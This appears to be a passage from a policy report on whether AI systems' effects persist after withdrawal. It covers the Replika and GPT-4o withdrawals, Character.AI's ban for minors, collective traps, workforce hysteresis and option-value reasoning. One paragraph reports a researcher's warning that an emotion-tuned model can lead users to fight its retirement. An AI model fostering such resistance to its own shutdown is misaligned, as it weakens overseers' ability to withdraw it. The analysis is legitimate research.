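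### Why some opinions fade and others stay

The table compares the experiments on feeds and conversations. In the first three rows, researchers took away something people were used to. The exception is the first effect on X, which comes from people who were newly given the algorithm.

| Influence | Study | First effect | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| X's algorithm | Gauthier and colleagues | 0.12 standard deviations toward conservative views | No reversal in other users seven weeks after switching off |
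| Facebook's and Instagram's algorithms | Guess and colleagues | Not measured | No significant change within three months of switching off |
| Access to Facebook and Instagram | Allcott and colleagues | No significant change in polarization after a six-week break | None five to seven weeks after the break |
| AI arguing against a conspiracy theory | Costello and colleagues, 2024 | Belief down by about 20% | Effect still present after two months |
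| AI arguing for a policy | *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | Shift toward the AI's position | 36–42% of the shift left after one month |
| AI arguing for a conspiracy theory | Costello and colleagues, 2026 | 12 to 14 points out of 100 | Fully reversed by an immediate correction |

The stock equation offers one way to fit these results together. Suppose an opinion drifts back toward its old position by a fifth each week, which roughly matches the one-month result for GPT-4o. A feed that pushes the opinion by 2 points a week will hold it 10 points from where it would otherwise be. If the push stops completely, about 2 of the 10 points remain after seven weeks. But if the feed has led people to follow accounts that keep pushing the opinion by 1 point a week, the shift shrinks only to about 6 points in that time and eventually settles at 5.

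This looks like hysteresis, but part of the cause is still at work because the feed leaves people following accounts that post every day. The effect of a single conversation can fade because nothing remains to repeat its arguments. An assistant could do something similar to a feed if it persuaded people to subscribe to a newsletter or join a forum.

The X experiment does not fully fit this explanation, because the opinions of people who lost the algorithm showed no sign of moving back. Either the accounts they followed supplied nearly all of the influence, or opinions formed over years of use fade much more slowly than those formed in nine minutes, or the algorithm had never changed these people's opinions.

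The first possibility would be the easiest to remedy. When X switches off its algorithm, it could show users which accounts they had followed on the algorithm's recommendation and offer to remove them, which would take each user a few minutes. Researchers could test whether those accounts sustain the effect by making the offer to a random half of the people who had used the algorithm and comparing the two groups' opinions some months later. If the groups' opinions diverged, the accounts had been sustaining the effect. If they did not, either the people themselves had changed or there had been little change to undo.

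## When withdrawal itself does harm or cannot be done alone

Withdrawing an AI system can be harmful or difficult even when using it has not permanently changed anyone. Losing the system may hurt people, as when a lonely person loses the chatbot they talk to every evening. Users may also be unable to end their dependence on a system alone, because everyone around them still uses it.

Withdrawal distress and collective dependence both differ from hysteresis. Distress adds to the residual effect, because grieving former users report lower well-being than people who never had the chatbot. But the withdrawal causes that gap, so a provider can shrink it by withdrawing the system differently, for example with a month's notice, which would not restore a lost skill. Collective dependence comes from people's circumstances, and each person might return to the old behavior quickly if the others did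 too.

### The Replika update

In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the companion app Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika's owner, Luka, then removed erotic role-play for users worldwide without warning. After the update, companions that had previously flirted replied "let's change the subject".

*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) compared 3,072 Reddit posts from the month before the update with 9,721 from the weeks after it. Negative posts rose from 23 to 141 a day, but total posting also increased, so their share rose less, from about 25 to 38 percent. Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13 to 0.65 percent of posts. After the update, far more posts mentioned refunds than mental health problems, with refund posts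 rising from 3 to 321.

The share of negative posts stayed high on all but one day until the data ended, nearly a month later. Luka restored the old version for long-standing users on March 24, too late for the study to show whether this ended the distress. The posts also come only from people who chose to write, and users who didn't mind the change had little reason to post.

In a separate experiment, De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. Users rated their expected mourning at 51 on a 100-point scale if the update made their companion cold toward them, compared with 8 if nothing changed. The option to go back to the old companion lowered the first rating to 39. These ratings are predictions about an imagined loss, and people often predict their own feelings badly.

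### GPT-4o and Character.AI

OpenAI ran into similar resistance in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, with GPT-5 and cut off most users' access to the old one. Thousands protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option for paying users. It set the final shutdown for February 13, 2026. According to Semafor's *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI's new normal*, OpenAI decided to shut the model down partly because its potential harms were difficult to limit.

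In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University analyzed 1,482 posts from the protest. About 27 percent showed an emotional attachment to the model, The Decoder reports. Some people wrote that they were grieving and wished they could have said goodbye. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted about 57,000 posts by theme and found that users also objected to practical problems such as short notice and poor replacements. Since all these posts come from a protest movement, they cannot show what share of ChatGPT's users felt this way.

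Users' attachment also delayed the withdrawal of GPT-4o, which stayed in use for about six more months after OpenAI first removed it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) recounts one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to fight its retirement. Attached users can therefore lengthen *T* in the formula *h* × *T*, and a reviewer who assumes that a provider can withdraw a system in an afternoon may overestimate the provider's willingness to do so.

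Character.AI lets users chat with invented characters. After a 14-year-old user's suicide had led to a lawsuit and pressure from regulators, the company announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat, its main feature, for users under 18 in order to protect them. It did so in late November. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, call the ban much needed but report that several users experienced it as "absolute hell". Users quoted in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) wanted stronger protection for minors, such as a block on sexual content, but still thought that a sudden, total ban did harm.

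The ban's average effect on minors is hard to determine. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) says the platform's age checks were weak enough that young people could sign up with a false age. Some who lost access may have returned this way, and others may have been better off within a week and never posted about it.

### Short distress or lasting change

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on how long such distress lasts. It covers 30 cases in which a company changed or ended a companion, including 15 for safety or compliance with rules. For 19 of the cases, the team ran text classifiers over 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments, from 90 days before the change to 14 days after it. They used unrelated forums, such as one about movies, to adjust for Reddit-wide changes.

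In an average case, the odds that a post expressed anxiety immediately rose by 10 percent, the odds of stress by 6 percent and the odds of suicidal expression by 11 percent, though the interval for suicidal expression includes zero. Stress then fell by about 0.4 percent a day relative to its earlier trend. At that pace, the increase in stress would disappear after two weeks, when the observations end.

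Most of this appears to be short-lived distress. People reacted more strongly when a change disrupted the relationship itself, for example by removing a character or banning romantic talk, but their anxiety, stress and depression also faded faster. No study has followed the same people long enough to rule out lasting harm in some of them. Even brief distress can have permanent consequences if someone in a crisis harms themselves, so a reviewer cannot ignore it.

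Do and colleagues' estimates are rough. A case counted only if users had visibly objected, except where people lost access completely, so the method favors the changes that upset people most. The classifiers also detect what people write, which is not a diagnosis.

How a company carries out the withdrawal seems to matter. The odds of lonely posts rose by an additional factor of about 1.5 when the company gave users no practical help, such as a way to export their conversations. With so few cases, the true factor could be from 1.1 to 2.1. Of the 30 changes, 22 came without such help and 20 without adequate notice. Do and colleagues also cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people felt less loss when they knew in advance that a conversation with an AI would end.

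Letting people go back is a more doubtful remedy. It reduced expected mourning in De Freitas's experiment, but Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that users who thought a change was reversible kept trying to fix their companion and could not let go. Those who had ended the relationship themselves seemed more at peace with it. When a company withdraws a chatbot because it is dangerous, restoring it would also bring back the danger.

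### How many people rely on a chatbot emotionally

How much harm a withdrawal does depends on how many users are attached, and developers have published little about this. OpenAI's August 2024 safety document for GPT-4o had a 300-word section on emotional reliance, according to *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026). A year later, a few days after GPT-5 launched, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the company had been tracking such reliance closely for about a year. In September 2025, OpenAI's economists reported that relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9 percent of ChatGPT messages.

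A reviewer cannot tell from that number how many people would suffer. The share would be 2 percent if every user sent one such message in fifty, but also if one user in fifty sent only such messages and everyone wrote equally often. A withdrawal would be much harder on the users who sent only such messages. A more useful measure would be the share of users who say they would have nobody else to talk to.

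A strong feeling for a chatbot does not amount to a disorder. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies, which concludes that people form meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots. The review also concludes that the studies do not show true attachment in the psychological sense or a behavioral addiction.

Experiments on longer use have had mixed results. In one cited by Do and colleagues, heavier users of a chatbot were lonelier, more emotionally dependent and less sociable. This could mean that heavy use isolates people, or that isolated people talk to chatbots more.

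Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, avoided this problem by randomly assigning 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Those who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely than the others (effect −0.10, p = 0.03) and spent more time with people in person. Some said they had asked others for help with tasks they would normally have given to AI. The two-week group was still less lonely two weeks after resuming AI use (−0.16, p = 0.02).

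Losing the assistant did these people some good. But 84 percent of them used AI mostly for productivity, and all of them had agreed to a break that they knew would end. A small average benefit is compatible with severe distress among a few people who lose a companion permanently. Like the social media experiments, the trial lacked people who had never used the product.

### The collective trap

Someone who is neither attached to a product nor changed by it may still be unable to leave, because leaving alone means missing out on what everyone else does there. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues studied this with American college students who used TikTok and Instagram, in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025). They asked students how much money they would want for deactivating their account while others stayed, and how much they would pay for everyone to leave, themselves included.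 Real money was at stake, so the students had reason to answer honestly.

The table shows the average amounts from the 2023 version of the paper, for four weeks without the platform. The last row follows from the other two.

| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment wanted for leaving alone | $59 | $47 |
| Payment offered for everyone to leave | $28 | $10 |
| Implied loss from being off a platform that others use | $87 | $57 |

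The last row follows from setting the value of a world without TikTok to 0 for a student. Let *U* be the value to the student of using TikTok when others use it, and *N* the value of staying off it when others use it. The student would pay $28 to get from *U* to 0, so *U* = −28. A student who leaves while others stay loses *U* − *N* = 59, so *N* = −28 − 59 = −87. The student is therefore worse off using TikTok than in a world without it, and even worse off staying off it while others use it.

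Economists usually value a free product by how much people would have to be paid to give it up. By that measure, TikTok is worth $59 to each user. Bursztyn and colleagues show that this measure is misleading when a product also harms people who don't use it, because the payment users ask for then includes compensation for the harm they would suffer as non-users. Users in the 2018 Facebook experiment who asked for a high payment may also have been thinking of being left out while their friends stayed.

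An AI assistant could create a similar trap where people compete. Suppose a teacher grades essays against each other and most of the class uses AI. A student who stops may learn more but gets worse grades, so each student keeps using AI even if all of them would prefer a class without it. An assistant used to plan a vacation is different, because other people's use of it doesn't make it harder to give up. Researchers could find out which uses of AI are traps by asking Bursztyn's two questions about each use.

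### Organizations that rebuild around a tool

An organization can become dependent on an AI tool even if none of its employees lose any skill. Suppose a profession has 1,000 qualified people. Each year, 50 of them retire and employers take on 50 trainees, who need four years to qualify. An AI tool then takes over the trainees' work, so employers stop hiring them. Five years later, a regulator withdraws the tool and employers go back to hiring 50 trainees a year.

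On the day of withdrawal, the profession still has 950 people, because the last trainees qualified only a year earlier. Nobody new qualifies for another four years, and by then only 750 are left. The number stays at 750, because 50 new people a year only replace those who retire. To get back to 1,000, employers would have to train 100 people a year for five years. The profession therefore shows hysteresis although none of its members do, and a review on the day of withdrawal would find only a fifth of the eventual shortage.

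Employers may also be trapped. An employer that keeps hiring trainees during the five years pays for their training, and its rivals can then hire them away. If only one employer stops training, it can hire people trained by others and loses little. If they all stop, there is soon nobody left to hire. Each employer may foresee this and still find it too expensive to be the only one that trains.

### Bans as natural experiments

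When a government suddenly blocks an AI system, researchers can observe what people who depend on it do without it. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on April 1, 2023, citing privacy concerns. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) compares how programmers' work changed in Italy and in other European countries over the same days, using data on more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code.

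Experienced programmers in Italy got less done on routine tasks after the ban. Less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code than before, perhaps because they were no longer spending time on suggestions that did not work. So losing the tool did not harm everyone who may have relied on it, at least in the short term.

The ban came four months after ChatGPT's release, when few employers could have reorganized their work around it, so a similar ban today would probably disrupt much more. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), an earlier version of the study, notes that there were no reliable data on how many people used ChatGPT. The comparison programmers still had access, so the study could not measure a residual effect.

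On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's new models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said it had to disable the models for every customer to comply, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). The government lifted the restrictions on June 30. AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that Fable 5 came back for everyone, but Mythos 5 only for selected American organizations.

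Nobody appears to have published a study of how those weeks affected users. Such a study would be a weak test of dependence anyway, because Anthropic had released the models only days earlier and the order did not cover its older ones. The case shows that a withdrawal aimed at some users can affect all of them. Withdrawing a system within days of its release also probably does much less harm than withdrawing it after years, because people have had little time to grow attached to it or reorganize their work around it.

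### When a harmful product is costly to remove

A plan that relies on withdrawal has to include the harm that withdrawal does. If *W* is that harm, the total rises from *h* × *T* to *h* × *T* + *W*, even if the system leaves no other lasting effect. Suppose a companion app does 2 units of harm a week and would otherwise run for another year, while removing it would do 150 units of harm to attached users. Keeping it for the year seems better, since that would do only 104 units of harm. Removing a product can therefore look more harmful than keeping it, even if it should never have been released.

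But this comparison assumes the users would keep the app indefinitely if the reviewer left it alone. Companies also close products for their own reasons, as they did in 11 of Do's 30 cases. If the app is going to close in a year anyway, the total harm is 104 + 150 if it stays available until then, and more if other people grow attached in the meantime, compared with 150 if it is removed now. The distress is then a reason to withdraw the app carefully, with notice and help for those who need it, and only rarely a reason to keep it. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) treats the risk that a companion will be discontinued as a harmful trait of the product, so a reviewer can weigh it before release.

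Collective dependence calls for a different correction. Withdrawing one product achieves little if people move to its rivals, but if every provider withdraws at once, users may lose much less than they would expect to lose by leaving alone. Students in Bursztyn's study wanted $59 each to give up TikTok for four weeks, but on average they would have paid $28 to have everyone leave. A regulator who took $59 per user as the cost of a ban would therefore overstate it.

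## Is lasting change a harm of its own?

A reviewer can add up the harm a system does while people use it, the harm done by withdrawal, and the residual effect. It is less clear whether persistence should also count as a separate harm. More evidence on skills, habits and beliefs would not settle this, because the answer depends on what makes lasting change bad.

There are four main views. On the separate-harm view, being unable to go back is bad in itself, in addition to whatever the change does to a person's life. On the duration view, a lasting harm is an ordinary harm that goes on for longer, and a complete estimate of severity already includes how long it lasts. On the caution view, persistence is not a harm, but it gives reviewers a reason to hold back while they lack facts, because they could not undo a mistake. On the consent view, it is wrong to change people without their agreement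 in ways that also change how they will judge the result.

Four cases show where these views differ. A chatbot helps someone quit smoking permanently. A driver who has used a navigation app for years can no longer read a map. A doctor who relied on detection software has lost the ability to spot early signs of disease. Two systems cause equal total harm, but people can stop the harm from only one of them on demand.

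### Harm that lasts longer

The duration view has two premises: a harm is bad because it makes people's lives worse, and a longer harm makes them worse for more time. If both are true, a reviewer needs no new category, only a complete sum. The total is then

h × T + L

where *L* is the loss that people suffer after withdrawal, added up week by week. If each point lost for a week counts as 1 unit of harm, a gap of 8 points that closes by a tenth every week makes *L* 80 units. A refresher course that costs the equivalent of 50 units and closes the gap at once would cap *L* at 50.

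How much a change matters depends little on permanence alone. Pugh (2019), in *No going back?*, points out that a scar from minor surgery and the loss of a limb by amputation are both permanent, yet nobody judges them alike. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, gives the example of a wisdom tooth, whose loss is irreversible but calls for no special precautions. On this view, irreversibility is an "amplifier" that makes a serious harm more serious but does not make a trivial one serious.

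Duration also amplifies benefits. The chatbot that ends a smoking habit does more good if the former smoker never starts again, so *L* is negative and lowers the total. The duration view can therefore answer the objection that all learning persists. A child who learns to read will probably never again be able to look at a street sign without reading it, and parents want this permanent change for their children.

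Critics also object that treating persistence as a separate harm counts the same harm twice. Suppose one system does 100 units of harm to each user within a week and has no lasting effect, while another does 80 units of harm to each user, all after it is withdrawn. A reviewer who adds 50% for persistence scores the second system at 120 and chooses the first, even though the first does more harm. To defend that choice, the reviewer would have to identify something bad about the second system that the 80 units don't already include.

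The charge of double counting is fair only if the reviewer's severity rating already includes the later weeks. A reviewer who rates severity from a four-week trial has an estimate of *h* but none of *L*, so a separate line for persistence adds missing information. The duration view can therefore support a separate line on the form without treating persistence as a separate kind of harm. Under this view, reviewers must follow people until the effect has gone, or estimate how long it will last, and enter the result once.

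### When people can stop only one of two equal harms

Suppose two apps disturb their users' sleep. After someone stops using the first app, they lose an hour of sleep a night for 50 nights, and nothing can shorten this. Former users of the second app also lose an hour a night, but they can end the effect on any day with a simple exercise, and they happen to do so after 50 nights. In both cases, a person loses 50 hours of sleep. On the duration view, the two effects are equally bad, but most people would probably rather have the second.

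Pugh draws a distinction that applies here, between conditions that simply end, like a common cold, and conditions with "full-blooded" reversibility, which people can control the end of. Pugh writes about deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes that doctors can later switch off. The alternative is an operation that destroys a small piece of brain tissue. Critics had objected that stimulation is not fully reversible, because inserting the electrodes can damage tissue and, after years of use, some effects continue even when the current stops. Pugh accepts this but argues that many important effects do stop with the current, and that this matters morally.

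Being able to control a treatment's effects matters more for a patient's autonomy than for their well-being. For well-being, a permanent surgical cure would be better than an equally good cure that depends on a device, because devices need maintenance and carry their own risks. But a patient who accepted the risk of a side effect may not want to live with it once it occurs. If doctors can switch the effect off, the patient can act on that preference and keep deciding as they learn what the treatment is like.

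Much of the value of control, however, is that it reduces the total harm. Suppose half of the users of a third app turn out to lose one hour a night and the other half three. Over 50 nights, the average loss is 100 hours. If the badly affected half are able to stop the effect and do so after ten nights, they lose 30 hours each instead of 150, and the average falls to 40. People who prefer a harm they can stop may prefer it only because they expect it to be smaller.

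The original example rules this out by making the totals equal once everyone's stopping is counted. The only remaining difference is the value of being in charge of one's own life, which seems real but modest. For example, someone who had planned to stay home all evening still has a complaint against a neighbor who locked the door from outside.

But whether people can control an effect is a separate question from how long it lasts. A chatbot may cause a bad mood that nobody can shorten but that passes in two days. A habit may last for years even though the person could drop it at any time, just as a former smoker could buy cigarettes again. Reviewers who care about control should therefore record who can end an effect and how fast, as well as how long it lasts. If two systems do about equal harm, reviewers should prefer the one whose effects people can stop, but it would be hard to justify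 accepting a much larger harm for that reason.

### Losses that nothing replaces

A better argument than control for treating lasting change as a separate harm is that some losses have no substitute. Sunstein finds this idea behind many people's concern for the environment. When a species of tiger dies out, those who mourn it mean that they have lost something unique, which they never valued in the way they value money, and not only that the loss is large or would cost a lot to compensate. Sunstein adds that such goods are not infinitely valuable. People will pay only so much to protect a beach, and they do not sacrifice everything to keep a friendship.

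Losing an ability might be like that. A driver who can no longer read a map can still arrive on time by using a navigation app. If getting there is all that matters, the app fully replaces the skill for as long as it works. But some people enjoy knowing how the parts of their town fit together, and even a better app would not make up for losing that, because spoken directions don't provide it. Others never cared for maps and would find the complaint odd.

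The doctor's lost skill at spotting disease is far more serious, but it fits the argument less well. If doctors and software together find as many cancers as before, with no more false alarms or unnoticed errors, patients have lost nothing. If they find fewer, the patients' loss is the missed cancers, which a reviewer can count. A serious loss is therefore not always a separate harm, and a loss that matters to only a few people can have a stronger claim to be one.

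Critics can reply that the word "irreversible" is too vague to support a separate category. Time runs in one direction, as Sunstein notes, so every act is irreversible in some sense. A couple who spent July in Greece can never spend that July anywhere else. In *The Concept of Irreversibility*, Manson (2007) distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the word and asks whether each is used only to describe a change or also to judge it.

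The best answer is to specify which state people should be able to return to, how soon, and how easily. The residual effect covers most of these points. Users can't get back an evening spent with a chatbot, but if former users and the never-exposed group are alike a month later, the chatbot has left no residual effect. Pugh similarly sets aside the trivial fact that a treated patient will always have had the treatment, and asks what can still change.

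Even with a clear definition, reviewers must still decide which lasting changes are losses. Defenders of the separate-harm view need a list of abilities and ways of life that are worth keeping for their own sake, and people will disagree about what belongs on it. A reviewer who writes the list alone may protect their own hobbies. Outsiders can also be poor judges of compensation. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, mentions that they may never know whether what someone received made up for a loss.

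The separate-harm view is thus plausible for a few losses, but it does not justify penalizing all lasting change. Sunstein concedes that the idea of unique goods is hard to apply and recommends no particular rule. A reviewer who accepts the idea would describe the loss in words rather than add points to a score, ask the people who might suffer it whether anything could replace it, and also consider any unique goods the deployment might provide. For example, a chatbot may cause some users to lose their own way of writing, but it may also let others have their first conversation in a language their grandparents spoke.

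### The value of waiting

The caution view comes from economics and has the clearest mathematics. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) give the example of authorities who must choose whether to preserve a redwood forest or open it to logging, without yet knowing what either choice will turn out to be worth. If they preserve the forest this year, they can still log it next year, but logging cannot be undone. Arrow and Fisher therefore argued that the authorities should reduce the expected benefits of logging to account for losing the option to preserve the forest.

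In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) studied a planned ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. Planners often replace an uncertain quantity with its expected value and then calculate as if that value were certain. Henry proved that planners who do this make irreversible decisions more often than they should, even if they are not averse to risk.

Business investment follows the same logic. Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) gives the example of a firm that can build a factory for $800 to make one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today, and from next year on it will sell for either $150 or $50, with equal probability. At 10 percent interest, building now yields an expected profit of $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises yields an expected $386 in today's money, even though the firm gives up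 a year's sales. The firm's opportunity to build resembles a financial option, which gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price. Building the factory uses up that option, so the option's value is part of the cost of building. Avinash Dixit and Pindyck later developed this approach in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994).

For example, suppose that releasing an AI system brings a benefit of 20 in each of two periods. With probability 0.4, it also causes a harm of 60, which appears in the second period. Reviewers withdraw the system as soon as the harm appears, so they lose the second period's benefit. Withdrawal may prevent all of the harm, or it may come too late to prevent any of it. Instead of releasing the system now, reviewers can run a trial during the first period that shows whether it is harmful.

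| Choice | Safe system (60%) | Harmful system (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now, withdrawal cures the harm | 20 + 20 = 40 | 20 | 32 |
| Release now, withdrawal cures nothing | 20 + 20 = 40 | 20 − 60 = −40 | 8 |
| Wait for the trial, release only if safe | 20 | 0 | 12 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If withdrawing the system would cure the harm, the reviewers should release it now, because releasing now is worth 32 and waiting is worth only 12. If withdrawal would cure nothing, releasing now is worth 8, so the reviewers should wait. A reviewer who applies the ordinary test, approving a system when its expected benefits exceed its expected harms, will still approve it in the second case. That reviewer mistakenly compares releasing now only with never releasing, when releasing later is also possible.

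If the system is safe, the reviewers get 20 in the second period whether they release it now or wait. By waiting, they lose the first period's benefit of 20 but avoid an expected harm of 0.4 × 60 = 24, so waiting is better by 4. This matches the rule in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) to commit only when the loss from delay exceeds the expected value of the information it would bring. If the probability of harm is below one third, the reviewers should release the system now. Between one third and one half, the ordinary test approves a release that they should postpone. Above one half, even the ordinary test rejects it.

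Persistence matters here even though it hasn't been counted as a harm. The first two rows have the same harm, 60, but differ in whether reviewers can still prevent it after they learn about it. A partial remedy can also change the decision. If a training program could undo the damage at a cost of 30, immediate release would be worth 20 + 12 − 12 = 20, and waiting would no longer be the better choice. The break-even recovery cost is 50, so a reviewer who holds the caution view needs to estimate the recovery cost before deciding to wait.

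The 8 also depends on reviewers withdrawing the harmful system. If the system has already done all the damage it will do, they could leave it running and keep the second 20. Immediate release would then be worth 16, more than waiting. A real case might be a navigation app whose users have already forgotten how to read maps. Withdrawing the app would not bring back the skill, and users would have trouble finding their way without it.

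Economists measure the advantage of waiting in more than one way. Let *R* be the value of releasing the system in the second period, which is 20 if it is safe and −60 if it is not, and let E stand for an expected value. Arrow and Fisher's option value is the gain from deciding with the trial's result instead of without it:

option value = E[max(R, 0)] − max(E[R], 0)

The first term is 0.6 × 20 = 12. The second is 0, because E[R] is −12 and a reviewer without further information would not release the system at that point. The option value is therefore 12. It cannot be negative, because a reviewer who learns more can still do what they would have done anyway.

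Pindyck compares the value of waiting with the value of the best choice available today, which gives 12 − 8 = 4. The two measures rest on the same reasoning, and Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, treats them as equivalent. But they give different numbers whenever immediate release would be the best choice without new information, as it is here. Pindyck's figure subtracts what the reviewers give up by waiting, so it is the one that measures their gain from postponing the release.

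### When waiting teaches nothing

Waiting has value only if people learn something in the meantime. Without a trial, reviewers who wait will know no more in the second period than they did in the first. They will then decide against release and get 0, which is worse than the 8 they could have had at the start. An OECD text on cost-benefit analysis lists the chance to learn as a third condition for option value, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility.

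A trial can also be too weak to justify the delay. Suppose it never wrongly flags a safe system but misses some harmful ones, which the reviewers then release. If it detects a harmful system with probability *s*, waiting is worth 12 − 24(1 − *s*), which exceeds 8 only if *s* is greater than 5/6. A four-week trial of an effect that takes a year to appear would have a much lower *s*, so delaying a release to run it would give up the benefits and gain almost nothing.

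Arrow and Fisher assumed that people would learn more about the forest whether or not anyone cut it down, which Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls "independent learning". That may not hold for AI. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, argues that laboratories can find direct effects but may miss what happens once many people have adjusted. In a school, for example, generative AI might demotivate students at first by making their work harder to assess, and later help them by offering personal tuition. If people can learn whether a system is harmful only through real use, delaying deployment to wait for that evidence also delays the evidence.

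Gans compares this with Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), which concludes that society should adopt such technologies gradually when it can learn about their risks over time. As Gans describes their model, society learns through the passage of time alone. The table shows how the chance to learn changes the best pace of early adoption in Gans's own model, compared with a case where learning is impossible. Optimists are planners who, on present knowledge, expect the benefits to exceed the harms, and pessimists expect the opposite.

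| How planners learn | Adoption can be reversed | Adoption cannot be reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Faster | Slower for optimists, often faster for pessimists |
| In the laboratory | No change | Slower for optimists, no change for pessimists |

Learning speeds up adoption most clearly when planners can reverse the decision to adopt, because they can try the technology and drop it if it does damage. But by reversing, Gans means ending the use of AI, and he assumes that the damage ends with it. If people stay changed after a system is switched off, the system belongs in the right-hand column, even if switching it off is easy.

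A limited release can be a good compromise. In the worked example, suppose the reviewers release the system to a tenth of users during the first period, and this reliably shows whether it is harmful. The benefit is 2 in the first period plus an expected 12 in the second, and the expected harm is 0.4 × 6 = 2.4. The total is 11.6, almost as much as from waiting for a perfect trial, and the reviewers learn from real use. Like a laboratory trial, the limited release has to identify harmful systems at least five times in six to beat full release. In a commentary based on a lecture, Gans (2024) also recommends small experiments, along with ways to make adoption easier to reverse.

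A limited release shifts the risk onto those who get the system first. If the harm is permanent, one user in ten suffers it for everyone else's benefit. That is easier to defend if those users volunteered and knew what might happen. A limited release also reveals only the effects that show up in small groups. A shortage of trained professionals or a collective trap may appear only when nearly everyone uses the system.

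### What a delay costs

Refusing to release a system also risks irreversible harm. A smoker who would have quit this year with a chatbot's help may get cancer before the reviewers finish their trial. Environmental regulators face the same problem. Sunstein observes that cutting fossil fuel use can mean building nuclear plants, which bring irreversible risks of their own, and that money spent on cleaner technology cannot be recovered. When both choices risk irreversible losses, the advice to avoid irreversible harm does not settle the decision, and the reviewer has to compare the size and likelihood of the losses on both sides.

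The worked example already includes these losses in the 20 that reviewers give up by waiting, but reviewers may weigh harms and lost benefits differently. Suppose the probability of harm is 0.3, so that waiting would prevent an expected harm of 18 but lose benefits of 20. Immediate release is then the better choice, at 16 against 14 for waiting. A reviewer who adds half again to irreversible harms, but not to irreversible losses of benefits, will compare 27 with 20 and decide to wait. If the same reviewer also adds half again to the lost benefits, the comparison is 27 with 30, and release is again the better choice. Anyone who gives irreversibility extra weight should therefore do so for both harms and lost benefits.

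Delay may also harm people who did little to cause the problem and are least able to bear the loss. Sunstein makes this point about poor countries and climate policy. If a regulator holds back an AI tutoring program for two years, a family that can pay a private teacher loses little, but a child without any other help may lose two years of mathematics. As with other gaps in schooling, that loss may last.

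Another argument against delay is that later generations will probably be richer and know more, so they may be able to repair damage that people today cannot. Sunstein reports this argument from the climate debate, and it also applies to lost skills if teaching improves. But later repair does little for people who need the skill now, and the argument fails if the teachers who could have passed the skill on have retired by then.

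Flexibility is not always worth preserving either. Reviewers who keep every option open may find, when the harm appears, that users protest, the provider asks for more time, and nobody wants to end a project that took years to build. In the worked example, failing to cure a curable harm lowers the value of release from 32 to 16, because the reviewers keep the second period's benefit of 20 but suffer the harm of 60. Sunstein calls the remedy "precommitment", after the story of Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast so that he could not follow the Sirens. Reviewers can decide before release what level of harm will end the deployment, and give up the freedom to reconsider under pressure. Precommitment matters most for companion chatbots and other systems whose users grow attached.

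Under the caution view, a reviewer should postpone or limit a release if the harm would be hard to undo and the delay would produce information worth more than the benefits people lose while they wait. Once the facts are known, persistence gives no further reason for caution, and the reviewer can go back to comparing totals. If everyone knew for certain that a system would leave its users unable to read maps, there would be nothing left to learn, and the caution view could not settle whether that loss was acceptable.

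### When the changed person approves

The simplest way to find out whether a lasting change is good is usually to ask the people who changed. Supporters of nudges have adopted this standard, saying that a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves". *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) distinguishes three kinds of case. In some, people already know what they want, and the nudge helps them get it. In others, the nudge helps people overcome a self-control problem. In the hardest cases, the nudge itself creates the preferences by which people later judge it.

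The smoking chatbot belongs to the second kind if its user wanted to quit, because that user can welcome the change both before and after. A companion chatbot may belong to the third. Suppose it slowly leads someone to prefer its company to that of friends, and after a year the user reports being happier than ever and has no wish to go back. A developer who relies on surveys of current users would approve any system that changes people enough to make them like it.

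Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, gives a sharper example. Someone prefers not to have children, but the government nudges them into adopting a child. They come to love the child and are glad of the nudge, as they could have predicted. By the "as judged by themselves" standard, the government did nothing wrong, even though it steered them toward a life they did not want and knew that the result would change what they wanted.

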